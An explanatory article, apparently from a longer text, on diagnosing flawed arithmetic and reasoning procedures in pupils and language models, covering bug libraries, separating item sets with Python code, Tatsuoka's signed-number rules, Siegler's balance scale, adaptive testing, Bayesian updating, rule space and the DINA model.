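An evaluator who knows what a model was trained on can look for gaps in the same way, by checking which features of the items always go together with the right answer and writing a candidate rule for each. In the bracket experiment, this would have produced the counting rule and the nesting rule but missed the first-bracket rule, which didn't fit the training data.

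Large language models are a harder case, because nobody can read all of their training text the way VanLehn could read the pupils' textbooks. That text probably contains a few examples of almost every kind of school problem, so an evaluator would have to look for rare kinds instead of absent ones. Children also seem to notice only a few features of a problem. For instance, they compare two digits for size, but no bug depends on whether one digit is twice the other. VanLehn's list has 22 such features, whereas a network might rely on one that no person would think of.

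Developers also can't tell from a gap how common a flaw will be. Equal digits were rare in all the textbooks, but only two pupils in the sample borrowed because of them. The approach is most useful when developers generated the training problems themselves and can check exactly what varies.

### Proposals from a language model

A language model can suggest flawed procedures far faster than a person, but some of its suggestions are vague or don't lead to the error they are supposed to explain. *Learning to Make Mistakes* (Ross and Andreas, 2025) introduces a method called MISTAKE to filter them. A model first invents three wrong answers to a question and suggests a misconception that would lead to each one. It then answers the question as a student with that misconception would. The method keeps the misconception if the model gives the same wrong answer.

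Suppose the question asks for the range of 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10, and one of the wrong answers is 17. The suggestion "believes the range is the largest number" leads back to 17, but "does not subtract the smallest number from the largest" is likely to fail because it could lead to many different answers.

Ross and Andreas trained the small model Llama-3.1-8B on its own suggestions over several rounds, giving more weight to those that passed. They used 1,857 school mathematics questions for which teachers had written the wrong options and labelled many of the misconceptions behind them. On held-out test questions, the model picked the wrong answer that matched a given misconception 44.4% of the time, up from 40.8% before training.

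The filter made a bigger difference to the quality of the invented answers. Without it, 22.6% of the small model's wrong answers matched one that a teacher had written, and with it 37.1% did. For the much larger GPT-4.1, which had no extra training, the filter raised the figure from 44.7% to 49.0%. The remaining 51% of GPT-4.1's filtered answers may still include real errors, since the teachers could write only three wrong options per question. The filter is also easier to pass because the simulated student chooses from only four options and can pick the original answer by luck.

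An evaluator can make the check stricter by asking for a program instead of a description. The program must reproduce the wrong answer that prompted it and give the right answer on the items the tested model got right. This rules out vague suggestions, but the errors described in a language model's training text are mostly human ones, so it may never suggest a flaw that only neural networks have.

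### Five candidates for one task

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how a language model answers questions of the form "What is a − b?", where a and b are positive whole numbers. Here are the correct procedure and four flawed ones in Python.

```
def correct(a, b):
    return a - b

def drop_sign(a, b):
    return abs(a - b)

def stop_at_zero(a, b):
    return max(a - b, 0)

def borrow_from_nowhere(a, b):
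    n = max(len(str(a)), len(str(b)))
    return (a - b) % 10**n

def by_digit(a, b):
    n = max(len(str(a)), len(str(b)))
    pairs = zip(str(a).zfill(n), str(b).zfill(n))
    return int("".join(str(abs(int(x) - int(y))) for x, y in pairs))
```

The candidate `drop_sign` comes from the errors that Jobanputra and colleagues observed, and `by_digit` is the smaller-from-larger bug. The other two are repairs for a procedure that can't produce a negative number. One writes zero, and the other borrows from a column that doesn't exist and continues. The evaluator can now compute every prediction before the model answers anything.

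| Procedure | 58 − 23 | 53 − 28 | 23 − 58 | 28 − 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `correct` | 35 | 25 | −35 | −25 |
| `drop_sign` | 35 | 25 | 35 | 25 |
| `stop_at_zero` | 35 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| `borrow_from_nowhere` | 35 | 25 | 65 | 75 |
| `by_digit` | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 |

All five procedures give the same answer for 58 − 23. An evaluator who tried only 23 − 58 and got 35 couldn't tell whether the model was using `drop_sign` or `by_digit`, but the two give different answers for 28 − 53.

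The evaluator might also think of a procedure that always subtracts the smaller number from the larger. It gives the same output as `drop_sign` for every a and b, so the two should share an entry. The faults are still different, because `drop_sign` finds that the result is negative and then omits the sign, while the other procedure never finds that the result is negative. Jobanputra and colleagues found evidence of the `drop_sign` fault in the models, whose internal activity differed between positive and negative results even though the answers often lacked the minus sign.

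### Procedures that are not on the list

The main weakness of a bug library is that it covers only the procedures people have put in it. If the evaluator always picks the best-fitting entry, a model with an unlisted flaw will get the wrong label, so the evaluator has to allow the result "none of these". This could matter for Qwen3-8B, because `drop_sign` explains only some of its errors. If no other entry fits, the evaluator should report that the procedure is unknown.

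Unexplained answers are also a good source of new entries. Brown and VanLehn used the diagnostic programs to pick out errors that no known bug could explain, then studied them by hand. After several thousand tests, they were finding only a few new bugs.

Langley and colleagues tried to do without a library. Their program, ACM, starts from a set of basic operations, such as adding ten to a digit or moving one column to the left. For each answer, it searches for sequences of operations that would produce it, then works out the conditions under which the pupil seems to use each operation. They tested ACM on simulated answers to twenty problems for each of the eleven most common subtraction bugs, and it found a plausible procedure every time. These answers contained no slips, and they had not yet tried ACM on real pupils. ACM depends on the operations and limits that its users supply, and it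 couldn't reproduce a known bug in which pupils reduce a digit in the bottom row. With a language model, the evaluator would have to guess what the basic operations are.

Neither "none of these" nor ACM helps if an unlisted flaw gives right answers throughout the test, because the model then looks as if it follows the correct procedure. To guard against this, the evaluator can add widely varied items that don't target a particular flaw. For subtraction, these might include longer numbers, repeated digits, zeros in every position, numbers written as words and problems set in a story. A thousand random items have a 95% chance of exposing a flaw that causes errors on only 0.3% of such items. They will still miss a flaw that depends on something the evaluator didn't think to vary, though inspecting the model's internals may suggest what that is.

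## Choosing items on which the procedures give different answers

When every procedure in the library is a program, an evaluator can choose which items to ask before the model has answered any. The evaluator runs every procedure, including the correct one, on every candidate item and records the answers in a table with a row per procedure and a column per item. Two equal answers in the same column are a collision. The evaluator then looks for a few columns that together distinguish every pair of rows. The items in those columns form a separating set.

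The five subtraction procedures in the previous section make ten pairs. The item 58 − 23 separates none of them, 53 − 28 separates four, and 23 − 58 separates nine. The item 28 − 53 separates all ten, so it is a separating set on its own.

One item is rarely enough for a longer list. To state the condition in general, let D(p, q) be the set of candidate items on which procedures p and q give different answers. A set of items S is a separating set if, for every pair p and q,

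S ∩ D(p, q) ≠ ∅,

which means that S contains at least one item from D(p, q). If D(p, q) is empty, no selection from the pool will work. The evaluator then has to add new kinds of items or, if the two procedures agree on every possible item, treat them as one entry.

Finding the smallest separating set is the minimum test set problem, which is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Trying every set soon becomes impractical, since a pool of 1,000 items contains more than eight trillion sets of five. But an evaluator seldom needs the smallest set, and a greedy method finds a small one. It picks the item that separates the most pairs of procedures, crosses those pairs off, and repeats with the rest.

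```
from itertools import combinations

def choose_items(procedures, items):
    pairs = set(combinations(procedures, 2))
    chosen = []
    while pairs:
        best = max(items, key=lambda x:
                   sum(p(*x) != q(*x) for p, q in pairs))
        split = {(p, q) for p, q in pairs if p(*best) != q(*best)}
        if not split:
            break            # these pairs collide on every item
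        chosen.append(best)
        pairs -= split
    return chosen, pairs
```

The function returns the chosen items and any pairs that the pool can't separate. With N pairs, the greedy method picks at most about 1 + ln N times as many items as the smallest possible set, and often far fewer than that. An evaluator who expects slips can wait until two or three items have separated a pair before crossing it off.

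Brown and colleagues considered something similar for the five-problem test at the end of their BUGGY game. They tried a routine that worked out which bugs were still possible and chose problems to separate them, but dropped it because it was slow and a simpler routine did surprisingly well. The simpler routine generated a wide variety of problems and tried to keep three that the simulated pupil would get wrong and two that it would get right. The game was simulating a known bug, so it could check directly whether a problem exposed it. But an evaluator doesn't know the model's procedure and has to plan for every entry in the library. Slowness is also much less of a problem with today's computers.

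### Detecting a flaw and identifying it

An evaluator who only wants to know whether a model has some flaw in the library needs less than a full separating set. The items have to separate the correct procedure from each flawed one, but two flawed procedures may give the same answers on all of them. VanLehn's 103 subtraction bugs and the correct method make 5,356 pairs, and only 103 of these include the correct method. The same greedy function will find a set for detection if it starts with only those 103 pairs.

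Whether an evaluator must identify a flaw or only detect it depends on the decision to be made. Detecting a flaw is enough reason to hold back a model that must subtract correctly. A developer who wants to repair the model, or to predict which users will get wrong answers, has to know which flaw it is.

*Beyond Local Accuracy* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a test for whether a procedure has a certain property needs to separate only the pairs in which one procedure has it and the other doesn't. For example, suppose the property is giving acceptable answers in a product that always subtracts a smaller number from a larger one. Of the five subtraction procedures, only `by_digit` lacks this property, and the single item 53 − 28 separates it from the other four. The evaluator can ignore the differences among those four, because they appear only when the answer is negative.

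### Eighteen rules for adding signed numbers

An early study of school arithmetic shows that a few items may be enough. In *Psychometric Approach to Error Analysis on Response Patterns of Achievement Tests*, Tatsuoka, Birenbaum and colleagues (1980) gave 127 eighth graders a 64-item test on adding and subtracting positive and negative whole numbers, just after three weeks of lessons on the subject.

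Their teachers had taught them to add in two steps. The student first finds the size of the answer by adding the two numbers' sizes if the signs match and subtracting the smaller size from the larger if they don't. The student then gives the answer the sign of the number with the larger size. Tatsuoka and colleagues listed what students might do at each step.

| Step | What the student might do |
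|---|---|
| Size | Choose the right operation; always add; always subtract |
| Sign | Take the sign of the larger number, the smaller number, the first number or the second number; always write plus; always write minus |

Combining three ways to get the size with six ways to get the sign gives 18 rules, one of which is correct. The researchers sorted addition problems with at least one negative number into six types, according to which numbers are negative and whether the larger one comes first. One of the most common errors was to always add the sizes and take the larger number's sign, which gives the wrong answer on four of the six types.

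| Item | Correct answer | Always add, larger number's sign |
|---|---|---|
| −6 + 4 | −2 | −10 |
| −3 + 12 | 9 | 15 |
| 3 + −5 | −2 | −8 |
| 12 + −3 | 9 | 15 |
| −5 + −7 | −12 | −12 |
| −14 + −5 | −19 | −19 |

So a student with this rule gets −14 + −5 right but writes 11 for −5 + 6, where the answer is 1.

To diagnose a student, Tatsuoka and colleagues turned each answer into two lists of ones and zeros, which they called error vectors. Each entry stands for one way of doing a step, with a one if the answer is consistent with it and a zero if the answer rules it out. Suppose a student writes −5 + 6 = 11. The student must have added the absolute values, but the plus sign could come from the number with the larger absolute value, from the second number, or from always writing plus. The same student then writes 7 + −9 = 16, again adding the absolute values. This time the plus sign could come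 from the number with the smaller absolute value, from the first number, or from always writing plus. Of these sign rules, only always writing plus is consistent with both answers.

| Answer | Size: right, add, subtract | Sign: larger, smaller, plus, minus, first, second |
|---|---|---|
| −5 + 6 = 11 | 0 1 0 | 1 0 1 0 0 1 |
| 7 + −9 = 16 | 0 1 0 | 0 1 1 0 1 0 |
| Both | 0 1 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 |

The bottom row multiplies the two rows above it, entry by entry, so an entry is 1 only if the rule fits both answers. The only one of the 18 rules that fits both is to add the sizes and always write plus. This rule predicts 7 for −3 + −4, which is what the student in the example wrote.

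Other rules take more items to identify. Tatsuoka and colleagues stated that four items are always enough if the student uses one rule consistently. The greedy method, applied to their 18 rules, finds four items that identify any of them.

| Items so far | Pairs that still collide | Flawed rules that still look correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 153 | 17 |
| −6 + 4 | 36 | 5 |
| −5 + −7 added | 12 | 2 |
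| −3 + 12 added | 3 | 0 |
| 3 + −5 added | 0 | 0 |

Three items are enough to detect a flawed rule, because every flawed rule gets at least one of them wrong. In each pair of rules that still give the same answers on all three, one rule always writes minus and the other takes the first number's sign. The fourth item separates them because its first number is positive.

No set of three items can identify all 18 rules. At least one item must have two negative numbers, because the correct operation and "always subtract" give answers of the same size whenever the signs differ. But on an item with two negative numbers, five of the six ways to choose a sign give minus, so the other two items would have to separate those five. Two items allow only four combinations of plus and minus, which is too few.

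Choosing items by hand is error-prone. Tatsuoka and colleagues listed three pairs of items as each sufficient to identify a student who always adds the absolute values and takes the larger number's sign. But one pair, −3 + 12 and −5 + −7, can't distinguish this student from one who adds the absolute values and takes the second number's sign, because both would answer 15 and −12. A program that tabulates the answers from all 18 rules finds this overlap immediately.

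The evaluator also has to keep the answers themselves, because marking them only as right or wrong loses most of the information. Five of the 18 rules always add and write a minus sign when both numbers are negative. All five are wrong on every item with opposite signs and right on every item with two negatives, so the evaluator cannot tell them apart using only right/wrong marks on these six item types, however many items are marked.

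### Why subtraction was harder

The students had learned to subtract by turning the problem into addition. They kept the first number, changed the minus to a plus, and changed the sign of the second number, so 7 − 8 became 7 + −8. Tatsuoka and colleagues found three ways a student might get this conversion wrong: leaving the second number's sign alone, changing both signs, or changing only the first number's sign. The student then had to add, possibly with one of the flawed addition rules above.

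With four ways to convert the problem and 18 ways to add, there are 72 combinations. Eighteen of these combinations give the right answer, −1, for 7 − 8. One is the correct procedure, and the other 17 contain at least one error. For example, a student might change the wrong sign and get −7 + 8, then cancel that error by giving the answer the sign of the first number, which makes it −1.

The researchers' full list allowed for more kinds of error than this and came to nearly 300 consistent rules for subtraction. They thought choosing items efficiently for so many rules would need new technology. A computer can now compare all of the about 45,000 pairs of rules in a moment, but no item can separate some of them. For example, a student who always gives the answer a plus sign will get the same result whether they correctly change the sign of the second number or mistakenly change only the sign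 of the first.

Testing addition first helps. If a student adds correctly, the four ways of converting 7 − 8 to addition lead to −1, 15, −15 and 1, so the evaluator can tell from one answer which conversion the student used. The same approach works for a model whose task has several stages, as long as the evaluator can set items that use only one stage.

Tatsuoka and colleagues also found that students taught with a number line made quite different errors from those taught with verbal rules. They had built their error vectors for the verbal rules and were unsure how well the vectors would work for the other students. An evaluator who reuses a set of items on a model with different training has the same reason for doubt, because the items separate only the procedures on the original list.

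### What 27 false corrects out of 64 means

Tatsuoka and colleagues reported that, in some cases, as many as 27 of the 64 items (42% of the marks) would have to change from right to wrong if false corrects didn't count. That was the highest number for any student. Their report gives no average, so we can't tell how much typical scores were inflated.

Two students in the report got similar marks on the same 16 items, seven additions and nine subtractions, but made different mistakes. One added correctly but never changed the second number's sign when converting a subtraction, so he got all seven additions right and every subtraction wrong. The other converted subtractions correctly but always added the two numbers' sizes and gave the answer the larger one's sign. She got three additions and five subtractions right. Their marks were 7 and 8 out of 16, but he needs help converting subtractions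 and she needs help adding numbers of opposite sign.

Striking out all eight of her right answers would be harsh in one respect. Her rule gives the right answer whenever the two numbers have the same sign, and a teacher might reasonably say that she can do those problems. An evaluator could say the same of a model that will be given only such problems. But the eight answers don't show that she can add numbers with different signs, and people may assume from a total mark that she can.

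### Giving each rule its own pattern of results

In *Three Aspects of Cognitive Development* (1976), the psychologist Robert Siegler designed a test around specific rules. Children saw a balance scale with weights on pegs at various distances from the centre and predicted whether it would tip left, tip right or stay level. The correct method is to multiply weight by distance on each side and compare the results.

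Siegler proposed four rules. Under Rule I, a child looks only at the weights. Under Rule II, the child also considers distance, but only when the weights are equal. Under Rule III, the child always considers both but has to guess or muddle through when one side has more weight and the other has more distance. Rule IV is the correct method. *The Balance-Scale Task Revisited* (Hofman, Visser and colleagues, 2015) gives the percentage of correct answers each rule should produce on each type of item. The table shows Siegler's six types, with the average for a test that has equal numbers of each.

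| Type of item | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Rule IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, equal distances | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the weights differ | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the distances differ | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Conflict, side with more weight falls | 100 | 100 | 33 | 100 |
| Conflict, side with more distance falls | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 |
| Conflict, scale stays level | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 |
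| Average | 50 | 67 | 67 | 100 |

Rules II and III have the same average score, so telling them apart requires looking at accuracy on each type of item. A child using Rule II is always right on conflict items where the heavier side falls and always wrong on the other two conflict types. According to the table, children should also get worse at one type of item as they move from Rule II to Rule III, even though they understand more. Similarly, a newer model that is less accurate than its predecessor on one type of item may be using a different procedure.

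Some children seem to use a rule that other researchers proposed after Siegler's design, adding weight and distance on each side instead of multiplying them. Suppose there are 3 weights at distance 2 on the left and 2 weights at distance 4 on the right. Multiplying gives 6 and 8, and adding gives 5 and 6, so both rules correctly predict that the right side falls. With 5 weights at distance 1 on the left and 2 at distance 3 on the right, multiplying gives 5 and 6, so the right side falls, but adding gives 6 and 5 and predicts the left. Siegler's types didn't distinguish conflict items on which the two rules agree from those on which they differ, so Hofman and colleagues split each conflict type in two, according to whether the addition rule gives the right answer.

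Sorting items into types also assumes that items of the same type are interchangeable. Several studies have found that children do better when the difference between the two sides is large, although researchers disagree about whether this holds only for extreme differences. In *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition*, Schapiro and McClelland trained a small neural network on the task. The network contained no explicit rules, but its answers often fitted Rule I or Rule II, and it reproduced nearly all the data on how children move from one to the other. A model's answers can therefore match a rule that it follows only approximately. To check for this, an evaluator can include easy and extreme cases of each type and see whether accuracy depends on the size of the numbers.

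### Seven policies that ordinary questions cannot separate

Luo and colleagues applied the same reasoning to a test of logical reasoning for language models. Each question gives some facts and rules and asks whether a statement is true, false or unknown, and a separate program works out the right answer. The researchers wrote seven simple policies, which are artificial test-takers whose behaviour they knew exactly. One is sound and the other six are flawed:

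- One repeats its original answer after any change to the facts.
- One changes its answer after any edit, whether or not the edit matters.
- One always chooses the same letter.
- One updates its answer correctly only under some assignments of the letters A, B and C to "true", "false" and "unknown".
- Two do well or badly depending on how the evaluator collects the answer. The model either writes a letter, or the evaluator compares the probabilities it gives to the three options.

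All seven policies give the same correct answers on the original questions. Luo and colleagues then added other kinds of items, one kind at a time.

| Items in the test | Groups the test can tell apart | Flawed policies that still look sound |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 1 | 6 |
| Edits that change the right answer added | 2 | 3 |
| Edits that leave the right answer unchanged added | 3 | 2 |
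| Both ways of collecting the answer | 5 | 1 |
| All six assignments of letters | 7 | 0 |

The first addition catches three policies, including the one that never changes its answer. The policy that reacts to every edit looks sound until it is tested on harmless edits, because the earlier edits all call for a new answer. The policy that depends on the assignment of letters is caught last. When the researchers left out any one of the four additions, at least one flawed policy looked sound again.

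The full test has 36 combinations of question version, letter assignment and way of collecting the answer, but two can be enough to separate the sound policy from the other six. There are 26 such pairs. In each, one combination uses an edit that changes the answer and has the model write a letter, while the other uses a harmless edit and has the evaluator compare probabilities. A single item can thus check several things at once. None of the pairs contains an original question, the only kind in a standard benchmark. The pairs detect a flawed policy but may not show which of the six flaws it has.

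These results can be worked out without running a language model, but they hold only for the seven policies on the list. Luo and colleagues also tested two small models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In their most balanced set of questions, the models answered 62% of the original questions correctly but passed the stricter test only 32% of the time. To pass, a model had to be right on both the original and the edit that changed the answer, and repeat its original answer after the harmless edit. The gap shows that accuracy on the original questions was a poor guide to how these models respond to changes, but it doesn't show which procedure they used. Because one kind of edit replaced a supporting fact and the other added an unrelated one, a model might also have responded to that visible difference instead of to the logic.

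### Choosing the next item from the last answer

A separating set is fixed in advance, but an evaluator can also choose each item based on earlier answers. Tatsuoka and colleagues programmed an adaptive test of this kind for signed-number addition and used it with seventh graders. After each answer, the program chose a next item that would rule out more of the remaining rules. If all 18 rules are equally likely, an adaptive test that starts with −6 + 4 and chooses later items well takes three items on average and at most four, while the fixed set always takes four.

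The program told students what rule they seemed to be using, gave them a short review lesson and tested them again, up to three times. Of the 50 students whose results were printed, 15 reached the correct rule. No comparison group had the lessons without the diagnosis, so the diagnosis may not be what helped them. When a student's answers fitted no single rule, the program recorded no diagnosis.

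When some procedures are more likely than others, a good next item is one whose answer should reduce the evaluator's uncertainty the most. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the p's are the probabilities of the remaining procedures. It is measured in bits, and a choice between two equally likely procedures has an entropy of one bit. The expected information gain of an item x is

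EIG(x) = H(now) − Σ P(y) · H(after answer y),

where the sum runs over the possible answers y. It is the entropy now minus the average entropy that will remain after the answer.

*Probe Before You Preach* (Xu and Yu, 2026) gives an example from school algebra that shows why the follow-up needs care. A student says that (−2)² is −4, when the answer is 4. The student may be squaring the 2 and then putting the minus sign back, which gives −(2²) = −4, or multiplying the base by the exponent, which gives −2 × 2 = −4. The student may also know the correct method and have made a slip.

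The two flawed rules give the same answer here because 2² and 2 × 2 are equal. For the power (−a)ⁿ, with a and n positive whole numbers, both rules give the same wrong answer only if aⁿ⁻¹ = n, and Xu and Yu show that the only such case is a = 2 and n = 2. A teacher is also likely to try (−2)² as one of the first examples.

A natural follow-up is (−2)³, which separates the rule of putting the minus sign back afterwards from multiplication. But that rule and the correct method both give −8, because the cube of a negative number is negative, so an evaluator who saw −8 might decide that the earlier mistake was a slip.

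Suppose the evaluator assigns a probability of 1/2 to the minus-sign rule, 1/4 to multiplication and 1/4 to a slip. The entropy of this distribution is 1.5 bits. If the student makes no slip on the next item, four options for that item compare as follows.

| Follow-up | Correct method | Minus sign put back | Base times exponent | Expected gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−5)¹ | −5 | −5 | −5 | 0 |
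| (−2)³ | −8 | −8 | −6 | 0.81 |
| (−2)² again | 4 | −4 | −4 | 0.81 |
| (−3)² | 9 | −9 | −6 | 1.5 |

For (−2)³, the answer has a 1/4 chance of being −6, which would identify the procedure, and a 3/4 chance of being −8. An answer of −8 would leave probabilities of 2/3 for the minus-sign rule and 1/3 for the correct method, an entropy of 0.92 bits. The average remaining entropy is therefore 3/4 × 0.92 = 0.69 bits, and the expected gain is 1.5 − 0.69 = 0.81 bits. Seeing the correct answer, −8, should make the evaluator more confident in the minus-sign rule, since its probability rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

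The procedures give three different answers to (−3)², so the response removes all the uncertainty about which one is in use. Many other items, such as (−5)², would do the same, so expected information gain doesn't rank one above another. Xu and Yu point out that these items still tie when slips are possible, if every item is equally prone to them. The evaluator can then choose the item with the easiest arithmetic to make slips less likely. Their paper establishes the algebra but has no valid results on students, because they withdrew its performance tables after finding that a script had filled in the numbers directly.

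Adaptive testing is more useful with a child than with a language model because a child, unlike a model, tires after a few dozen problems. If the questions are short, an evaluator can ask the model every item in a large set that separates the procedures. Adaptive testing becomes worthwhile when each item takes a lot of time, for instance when the model works for hours on a programming task and an expert has to check the result. But if the model slips on an early item, the program may discard the true procedure and choose all the later items to separate the wrong ones, a risk that a fixed set avoids.

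## Deciding which procedure is in use when answers are noisy

A model that subtracts correctly sometimes writes a wrong digit, and a model with a flawed procedure sometimes happens to get the right answer, so the answers to a separating set don't identify the procedure with certainty. An evaluator can weigh this evidence with Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of each procedure before the test by the probability that this procedure would produce the observed answer, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one.

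Take the item 503 − 145. The correct procedure gives 358. A procedure that changes the zero to a nine when borrowing, but takes nothing from the hundreds, gives 458. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has this flaw. If it does, it writes 458 in 95% of cases and otherwise gets lucky. If it uses the correct procedure, it makes some error 5% of the time but writes exactly 458 only 0.5% of the time. After an answer of 458, the probability of the flaw is

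(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.005) ≈ 0.95.

An evaluator who records only that the answer was wrong has to replace 0.005 with 0.05, and the probability then comes to about 0.68.

Odds are easier to use when there are several answers. The odds of the flaw start at 1 to 9. An answer of 458 is 190 times as likely with the flaw as without it, so the odds become 190 to 9. Each further answer multiplies the odds again, as long as slips on different items are independent.

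| Evidence from exposing items | Probability of the flaw |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| One wrong answer, details not recorded | 68% |
| One signature error | 95% |
| One signature error and one right answer | 53% |
| Two signature errors | 99.98% |

These figures depend on the estimates behind them, and 0.5% may be too low. A model that uses the correct method but fails once to reduce the hundreds digit also writes 458. If that happened 2% of the time, one answer of 458 would raise the probability to only 84%. The starting probability also matters. If it were 1% instead of 10%, one signature error would raise it to 66%, assuming the original 0.5% estimate.

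The same calculation works for a whole bug library, including an entry for "none of these". Suppose that under "none of these" a thousand possible answers are equally likely, while each listed procedure has a 5% chance of a slip, which is equally likely to produce any of those answers. An answer that no listed procedure predicts is then 20 times as likely under "none of these" as under any listed procedure, so two or three such answers are enough to make "none of these" a serious candidate.

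### Why a single ability score doesn't fit

Test designers usually deal with noise through item response theory, which gives each test-taker one number for ability, θ, and each item a difficulty, b. In a common version, which Tatsuoka (1987), in *Toward an Integration of Item-Response Theory and Cognitive Error Diagnosis*, uses as a starting point, the probability of a right answer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.7a(θ − b))),

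where a measures how sharply the item separates strong test-takers from weak ones. The theory assumes that a right answer becomes more likely as ability rises. It also assumes that, for people of equal ability, success on one item has no bearing on success on another.

Flawed procedures break both assumptions. On Siegler's balance scale, a child who advances from Rule II to Rule III gets worse at one type of item. If two pupils have the same ability score, the one who missed a borrowing item because of a bug will probably miss the next one too. Often no single order of difficulty holds for all pupils. For example, pupils who choose the longer decimal miss pairs that are easy for pupils who choose the shorter one, and vice versa.

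Birenbaum (1981), in *Error Analysis*, studied how false corrects, which are right answers produced by wrong rules, affect a test's dimensionality, the number of separate abilities needed to explain the answers. She identified the rules behind students' answers to a signed-number test and scored the students on whether those rules were correct. She then compared these scores with ordinary marks on dimensionality, reliability and estimates of ability, and concluded that ordinary marks convey little information by comparison.

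Tatsuoka and colleagues described two students with similar marks. Rescoring would leave one at 7 out of 16 but cut the other from 8 to 0, because all her right answers came from a flawed rule. If the diagnosis is wrong, however, a student could lose marks for answers reached by a correct method.

### Rule space

Kikumi Tatsuoka's rule-space method keeps the idea of a bug library but allows for slips. Tatsuoka had noticed that searching for exact bugs worked poorly because students sometimes change rules for no apparent reason, according to *Kikumi Tatsuoka*, a 2003 Teachers College profile.

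The method starts with a Q-matrix, a table of the skills each item requires. A small one for subtraction might look like this.

| Item | Subtract digits | Borrow | Borrow from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 − 23 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 53 − 28 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 503 − 145 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A pupil who lacks only the last skill should get the first two items right and the third wrong. Each combination of missing skills predicts a pattern of right and wrong answers. A flawed rule can also produce its own pattern. Some pupils always add 10 to the numerator when borrowing. They turn 4 1/5 into 3 11/5 instead of 3 6/5, but they correctly turn 4 3/10 into 3 13/10. Tatsuoka therefore recommended including at least one item with a denominator other than 10.

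Tatsuoka then turned each pattern into a point on a two-dimensional map. One coordinate is the ability score θ. The other measures how unusual the pattern is, and is high when a pupil gets hard items right and easy ones wrong. Because of slips, pupils who share a rule form an oval cloud around that rule's point. To diagnose a new pupil, the program finds the two nearest rule points, allowing for the spread of each cloud, and uses Bayes' theorem to choose between them.

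With a 40-item test of fraction subtraction, the rule space program assigned almost 90% of 535 pupils to one of 39 sources of error. DEBUGGY had failed on about half of the pupils with something to diagnose, but the comparison favors rule space because it accepts a much looser match. For two of the rules, Tatsuoka calculated that a pupil would most often make five or six slips. Some of the diagnoses counted in the 90% may also have been wrong. Tatsuoka and Tatsuoka (1992), in *A Psychometrically Sound Cognitive Diagnostic Model*, later checked the method's diagnoses against the effects of remedial teaching and reported strong support for them.

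The method assumes that slips on different items are independent and that the list includes the pupil's rule. Some of the undiagnosed pupils handled whole numbers and fractions separately when an item needed no borrowing, and otherwise converted everything to improper fractions. Tatsuoka's list included both procedures but not this combination.

The diagnosis also depends on the Q-matrix, and two experts who solve the items differently will write different ones. *Exploring the Logic of Tatsuoka's Rule-Space Model for Test Development and Analysis*, a tutorial on the method by Gierl, Leighton and Hunka, uses the sum 2 1/2 + 4 2/4 and lists converting to improper fractions as a required skill. But a pupil could add 2 and 4, then add the two halves, and get 7 without converting anything. The diagnosis would credit this pupil with a skill they may not have. *Curriculum Brain* (2026) identifies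 building Q-matrices by hand as the main obstacle to using such methods at scale.

### The DINA model

The DINA model (short for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate") uses the same kind of table but estimates the probability of a right answer directly. Let αₖ be 1 if the test-taker has skill k and 0 if not, and let qₖ be 1 if the item requires that skill. Then

η = Π αₖ^qₖ and P(right) = (1 − s)^η · g^(1 − η).

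The product η is 1 only if the test-taker has every skill the item requires. In that case the answer is right unless they slip, which happens with probability s. Otherwise η is 0 and the answer is right only if they guess correctly, which happens with probability g. If s is 0.05 and g is 0.1 for 503 − 145, a pupil with all three skills has a 95% chance of getting it right. A pupil who lacks one, two or all three of them has a 10% chance.

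DINA assumes that strength in one skill can't make up for the lack of another, and that slip and guess rates vary by item but are the same for everyone. *A statistical framework for dynamic cognitive diagnosis in digital learning environments* (2025) uses DINA partly because it is easy to interpret and needs relatively little data.

The parameter g can hide flawed procedures. Suppose that half of the pupils who don't understand decimals always choose the longer one and the other half always choose the shorter one. On any pair of decimals of different lengths, half of these pupils will be right. DINA will therefore estimate g at 0.5 and model them all as guessing at random, even though every answer is predictable from the pupil's rule.

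An evaluator can avoid this by using a model that gives each procedure its own group of test-takers. James Paulson built one for signed-number addition, and *Derivation and test of predictions of a discrete latent state model* (Yamamoto, 1983) tested it on 129 students' answers to 20 items. The model assumes that, for the size of the answer, each student follows the correct rule, always adds, always subtracts or guesses. A similar list covers the sign, and students in any group can also slip. Yamamoto found that the model accurately predicted both the students' scores and how consistently different parts of the test classified them. Because guessers have their own group, the model doesn't have to attribute false corrects to luck.

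### Skill profiles of language models

Researchers have used cognitive diagnosis on language models, mainly to replace a single benchmark score with a profile of skills. *From Scores to Skills* (2025) did this for financial language models, using a Q-matrix written by experts. Two larger projects in 2026 used software to build the Q-matrix.

In *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, Liu, Xu and Gu (2026) fitted DINA to the results of 2,765 models on 903 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. They grouped the problems into 28 skills by the similarity of their text, then used the models' results to adjust the table. Some of the adjustments make sense. For example, a problem that asks for the shortest distance from the origin to a curve was grouped by its text under "range of functions". The adjusted table adds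 "solve equations", which the solution also requires.

The average guess rate was 0.15, but the average slip rate was about one half, so a model with every skill listed for a typical problem would still get it wrong about half the time. Slips are supposed to be occasional, so the 28 skills must leave out much of what makes these problems hard. A right answer is also only about three times as likely from a model with the listed skills as from one without them, whereas the corresponding ratio for the signature error 458 was 190. Averaged over all skills, the estimates gave almost the same ranking of models as plain accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.96, so any new information is in the differences between skills. Models in the DeepSeek family, for example, averaged 0.58 on common divisors and multiples but 0.20 on vector operations.

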